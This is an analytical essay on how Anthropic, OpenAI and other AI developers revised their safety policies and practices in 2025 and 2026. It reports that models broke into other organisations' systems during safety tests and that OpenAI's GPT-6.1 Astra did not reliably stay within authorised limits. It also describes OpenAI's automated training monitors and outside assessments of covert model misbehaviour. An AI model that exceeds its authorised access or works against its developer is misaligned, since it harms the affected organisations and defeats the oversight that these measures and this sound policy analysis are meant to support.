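Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it created to hold itself accountable, the power to request an outside review. In July it narrowed the group entitled to see a complete risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also decided that its threshold for automated AI research would not count as crossed while the overall pace of progress was steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The promised delays and compulsory reviews both depend on that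 threshold.

After readers asked about pausing, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the July text, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require it. This statement of intent is much weaker than the old commitment.

### How the three reasons fit together

In its announcement, Anthropic said a combination of factors had made the old policy unworkable. One was that its tests gave unclear answers. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

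The company had also hoped in 2023 that by the time models became very dangerous, the world would see the danger and governments would help to coordinate safeguards. Instead, it wrote, government action on safety had "moved slowly", policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This example somewhat exaggerates the problem, because RAND was describing its fifth and highest level of security. The firm requirement in Anthropic's old policy was closer to the fourth, although Anthropic warned that more might be necessary.

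These problems make a pause by one company expensive and ineffective. Rivals could win its customers while it worked on safeguards that might take years. The danger would hardly fall, because someone who wanted a dangerous model could soon use a rival's. Ambiguous test results would also make it hard for the company to persuade anyone else to stop. If a law bound every developer, a pausing company would lose fewer customers and the pause would reduce the danger more.

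Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on competition. According to Futurism, he told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and the board unanimously approved the new policy.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky published a much longer explanation on the day of the announcement. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In his view, the main reason for the rewrite was that the old policy was badly designed.

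Karnofsky argued that the misuse part of ASL-3 had worked well because it was difficult but achievable. It gave many departments a common goal, and the company built better filters than it otherwise would have. He judged the security part a mixed success, because staff disagreed about what it required and it may have diverted effort from more basic protections. The prospect of ASL-4 did not create the same urgency. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed hackers in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the result would be similar. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

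He also thought that the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop, at great cost and with little public benefit, so people felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make an unreasonable decision.

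Williams and Freund think a pause could at least have prompted others to act by showing that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Karnofsky thought that, in the current political environment, a pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He did not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he did not want to promise one in advance.

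Karnofsky denied that a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted the change, saying he had given up on sufficient regulation some time before. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as writing that "the situation might be different" if there were strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power. On his account, the political climate was one reason the old policy was a bad idea, but it did not prompt the rewrite.

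### Policy withdrawn and policy that never came

Anthropic's complaint about politics covers both the government's withdrawal of policies that were already restraining developers and its failure to introduce policies that developers hoped for. Only the withdrawal can clearly be attributed to the 2025 policy turn.

| Policy | What happened | Would it have made a pause easier for Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
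| Biden's reporting duty | Trump withdrew it in January 2025 | Hardly, because rivals had only to report, not to add safeguards |
| A federal law requiring strong safeguards | Congress never passed one | Yes, because rivals would have had to meet the same standard |
| Government help in securing model weights | Anthropic hoped for it but could not count on it | Yes, because a pause could have been shorter or unnecessary |
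| State and European rules on safety frameworks | They arrived in 2025 and 2026 | A little, because they mainly require companies to publish and follow a framework |

Trump's withdrawal of Biden's executive order explains very little about why Anthropic removed its pause commitment, because Anthropic would still have had rivals with no legal duty to pause if the order had stayed in place. The lack of a strict federal law explains much more, but there was no such law in 2023 either, when Anthropic made the commitment.

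Anthropic had made a promise it could keep only if governments eventually bound every other developer too, and the 2025 policy turn made such a law less likely. How much less likely depends on what would have happened under a different president. After the veto of California's SB 1047, even without Trump, Congress would have been unlikely to pass a law strong enough for Anthropic to keep its pause commitment by February 2026, though government help with security might have been more achievable.

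Restoring Biden's order would not solve the problem Anthropic described. A law binding all developers might, but it would go well beyond the policy in place before the 2025 policy turn.

### How much the statement proves

The rewrite came 13 months after the inauguration, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments thezvi reproduces, recalled that early discussion of something like version 3 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Karnofsky began to push for it that February. The timing therefore fits the policy explanation better than the publication date suggests. However, January 2025 was also the month in which DeepSeek released R1 and Karnofsky joined the company full-time. He had always regarded such policies as less binding than many of his colleagues did, so his arrival is another plausible cause.

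Anthropic may have acted when it did because its models were becoming more capable. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would not in itself have forced a pause, because the required security was already in place. But Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and that requirement. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders also saw a reasonable chance of reaching the much more demanding ASL-4 thresholds within two years. Keeping the pause commitment had required little sacrifice in 2023 but was about to require a great deal, and this would have been true under any government.

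Politics may also have been a convenient excuse, although criticizing the political climate carried some risk for Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. The company also admitted that it had overestimated how clearly tests could show that a model was dangerous. Other employees gave broadly compatible accounts. Sam Bowman wrote that they had "misjudged what the environment would look like", and Thomas listed changing political will among the reasons the original approach had failed. None of them pointed to a particular decision by the Trump administration.

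A better test is whether Anthropic had worked for the regulation whose absence it regretted. Williams and Freund think it did less than its own reasoning called for. Mowshowitz argues more harshly that a company that gives up a promise because nobody wants regulation should have been loudly calling for regulation. Anthropic did endorse California's law and oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. But by its own description, it had been championing transparency rules, which would not have stopped a rival from continuing while Anthropic paused. Its lobbying therefore did little to solve the problem it cited as a reason for the rewrite.

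### Criticism and replies

The critics' main complaint was that people had relied on the old policy. Few of them wanted Anthropic to keep it exactly as it was. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise.

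Mowshowitz agreed, and gave the company credit for announcing the change before having to act on it. But he no longer regards its promises as commitments, and he expects the roadmap's goals to be a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

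Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, said that Anthropic had used its commitments to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. If so, the company may have helped to bring about the lack of regulation that it later cited. Thomas replied that the company had instead aimed to show that such rules worked so that governments could write them into law. He conceded that he and other employees had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they should have, and called this poor judgement.

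Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, especially for models that outsiders cannot use. But they noted that the company still largely assesses itself, and that it could have promised more regardless of what rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. Karnofsky's general dislike of rigid commitments explains why Anthropic left out such undemanding promises better than competition or the political climate does.

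### Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pause pledges, but neither company has explained its decision in as much detail as Anthropic. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulators. Google DeepMind's leadership therefore seems to have shared Anthropic's view of the problem, though the remark was about slowing development in general, not the changes to Google DeepMind's safety framework. It also concerned rules that did not yet exist rather than rules that Trump had removed.

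Meta recorded its change in a log but does not appear to have attributed it to politics or its rivals. It published its new framework on 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's. Williams and Freund had warned that other companies might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The dates are consistent with that, but six weeks is a short time to rewrite a framework, and Meta may well have started earlier.

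## Practices that tightened in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards against biological misuse within six months of Trump's inauguration, and in the summer of 2026 both interrupted some of their own training or testing. Most of this tightening came before federal pressure returned with the White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. This doesn't fit the explanation that low federal pressure was enough to make developers loosen their safety practices. Competition was still intense, so the simplest version of the competition explanation doesn't fit either.

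### Biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. The main addition was a set of filters to block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic added them because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It later wrote that it had developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with its own policy, at a reasonable cost to the company.

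OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "high" for biological and chemical risk and switched on the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

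Six days later the White House published its deregulatory AI Action Plan. No federal rule required either company's safeguards. Both companies were applying their own thresholds to models that had come close to reaching them.

These filters were a fairly undemanding precaution, though, because they let a company release its model on time. Eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had also relaxed the more demanding part of ASL-3, which concerned theft by its own employees. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April. The two companies were tightening some practices and loosening others in the same few months, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that predicts a single direction.

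OpenAI extended its precautions to cyberattacks in late 2025. Bloomberg reported in December that the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, and was setting up a council of experienced cyber defenders to advise its teams (Coulton, 2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as high-risk in cybersecurity, followed two months later.

### New laws on safety frameworks

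While the federal government was arguing against regulation, California, New York and the European Union turned parts of the voluntary system into law.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models against theft |
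| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a summary of risk assessments by the time a new model is released, report critical incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. The final version of New York's law sets its start date, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

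Developers responded with documents written for these laws. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, naming the Californian and European rules but not New York's. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework would remain its own approach and may go beyond the law. For example, the Preparedness Framework applies to models regardless of the computing power used to train them, while the legal duties depend on specific amounts.

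Much of the new document describes what OpenAI was already doing, so it is weak evidence of better practice. But it covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. European law therefore seems to have brought back part of what OpenAI removed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

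California's law also covers late system cards. From January 2026, a large developer that released a new frontier model weeks before publishing its risk assessments would probably violate it. But none of the three laws requires a developer to stop training a model, so they can't by themselves explain what happened that summer.

### OpenAI slows down

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Immediately after the breach, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let this work resume case by case.

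OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. When training resumed, it did so under stricter rules:

- Automated monitors would check all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
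- The system would aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.
- If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a substantial ongoing use of computing power for a company short of it, and much harder to dismiss as public relations than a new document would be.

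Separately, OpenAI decided to slow development of Astra, its next major model, until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and added that Astra had played no part in the breach. At the critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

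On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It began releasing Astra two days later, but only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction also suited OpenAI commercially. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was courting customers who wanted AI to defend them against cyberattacks and saw these sales as a critical source of revenue.

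Another incident followed on 20 September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

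### The missing framework

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that the company was still working on a framework to codify this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders can use it. It cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any terms for releasing that model.

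The delay matters because California's law requires a company to follow its published framework. The law less clearly applies to a measure announced only in a blog post, so OpenAI could probably drop such a measure with less legal risk.

### Anthropic's pauses

In the summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

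On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. The company would put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said this one was not a response to any specific incident. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

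Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, Anthropic was giving up nearly half of a typical lead. But according to WPXI, METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even a company that lost six full weeks of the year would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it previously made in 92.

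The other measures were more modest than the rules Amodei wanted for the whole industry. He proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic had begun a voluntary 14-day wait and had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

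Anthropic had removed its pause commitment nine months earlier, so in this respect it acted more cautiously than its written policy required. Critics usually worry that developers will do less than their policies require. The delay still gives outsiders less assurance than the old commitment did, because Anthropic can choose not to delay next time.

### The accord and the outside assessors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down and warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord, which provides for outside audits, came 17 days later.

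OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November. The table shows what each would examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring system | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
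| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI could choose which employees Apollo spoke to and withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Transluce had access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance.

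The arrangement was a clear improvement on earlier outside testing. In June, METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. For its November assessment, METR would get training records, intermediate versions of the model and the monitoring system's logs, which was much closer to the access it had said it needed. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research called its right to explain publicly what limited its work an essential part of the deal. Apollo added, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

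The accord seems to have played a limited role in producing the assessments, since OpenAI had already promised to match Anthropic before signing it. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took this as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, and noted that it cited the accord but not Altman's earlier and stronger promise. The accord may have made it harder for OpenAI to abandon that promise altogether, but it did not stop OpenAI from offering less than Altman had said.

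### The order of events

| Date | What happened | Immediate trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic adds biological safeguards | Capability threshold |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI adds biological safeguards | Capability threshold |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its compliance framework | State and EU law |
| July 2026 | OpenAI restricts research runs that execute code | Incident |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI slows Astra | Capability threshold |
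| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI discloses its two-week training pause | Incident and capability threshold |
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic discloses its pauses | Incident |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, and OpenAI follows | Amodei's concern about pace, then a rival's promise |
| By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI announces a second halt in training | Incident |
| 28 September 2026 | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests |
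| **29 September 2026** | **Six companies sign the White House accord** | |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI names its outside assessors | Earlier promise and the accord |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | None, according to Anthropic |

Ten of the twelve steps came before the accord, so it cannot have caused them unless companies saw it coming, which is possible for the steps taken in September. Federal interest in safety had also begun to return by June, when Trump signed the order on early government access to new models, so the summer of 2026 is not a perfect example of tightening without federal pressure. The biological safeguards of 2025 are a better example because both companies introduced them before there was any sign of a reversal.

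Competition had not eased either. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause had hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. OpenAI paused without knowing this, which suggests it was not just responding to its rivals.

Competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. He has an interest in this account, but OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits it. Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay either. Its shares, which had listed on 19 November,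 rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though other news may have contributed.

### What else could explain the tightening

The best explanation for several of these steps is that models became more capable. The biological safeguards and the Astra slowdown followed tests that could not rule out a dangerous ability, and the companies had decided in advance what they would do in that case. Astra was not involved in the breach, so its slowdown is especially useful evidence that a written threshold could still change a developer's behaviour well into the policy turn. OpenAI had made this threshold easier to reach in its April 2025 revision, which otherwise mostly weakened the framework.

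The incidents better explain the restrictions on research and the new monitoring. OpenAI insisted in August that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But in November, OpenAI wrote that the breach had shown why it should not rely on isolated test environments alone, and said its stronger safeguards began in July. The breach was probably the main reason these changes came when they did, even if OpenAI would have needed some of them for Astra anyway.

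State law may have made the thresholds harder to ignore. Since January 2026, a developer that breaks its own framework has risked a fine in California, and a watchdog had already accused OpenAI of doing so in February. If OpenAI had carried on with Astra as before, it would have faced a much stronger accusation of the same kind. This would be an effect of state pressure, which suggests that the policy explanation may be right that government pressure matters but overlook sources other than the federal government.

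Fear of lawsuits is a plausible cause but harder to date. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit came too late to explain the summer's pauses. It probably did not prompt the outside assessments either, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows that Transluce and OpenAI had reached an agreement by 13 November. But OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen in July that the company might be sued.

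Companies may also have wanted to influence future regulation. Amodei used his November essay to propose a federal law, and hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed common safety standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argued that such standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind. A developer that has already paused has a stronger case for requiring its rivals to pause too. Some critics suspected self-interest, and Asianet Newsable mentions their concern that tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards.

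### Tightening after neglect

Safeguards added after an incident do not show that a company took the risk seriously beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every use of a model with tools. Bonta went further, alleging in a lawsuit that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is unproven, but if he is right, the 2026 measures partly repaired damage that OpenAI's own priorities had caused.

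The tightening therefore does not rule out that the policy turn had an effect in 2025. Developers could have become careless when officials lost interest, and then tightened their practices when the consequences became obvious. But the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring are not evidence of loosening either, because there is no sign that it monitored this kind of work more closely under Biden. Its models were also much less capable then, so the same gaps would have been less dangerous.

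Developers mostly tightened different practices from the ones they had loosened. In 2026 they improved the security of their training systems, monitored their models more closely and gave some outsiders better access. Anthropic did not restore its pause commitment, and OpenAI does not appear to have restored its promises of independent audits or of tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse. OpenAI may also have loosened one practice while it tightened others. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the breach. OpenAI says the team still exists.
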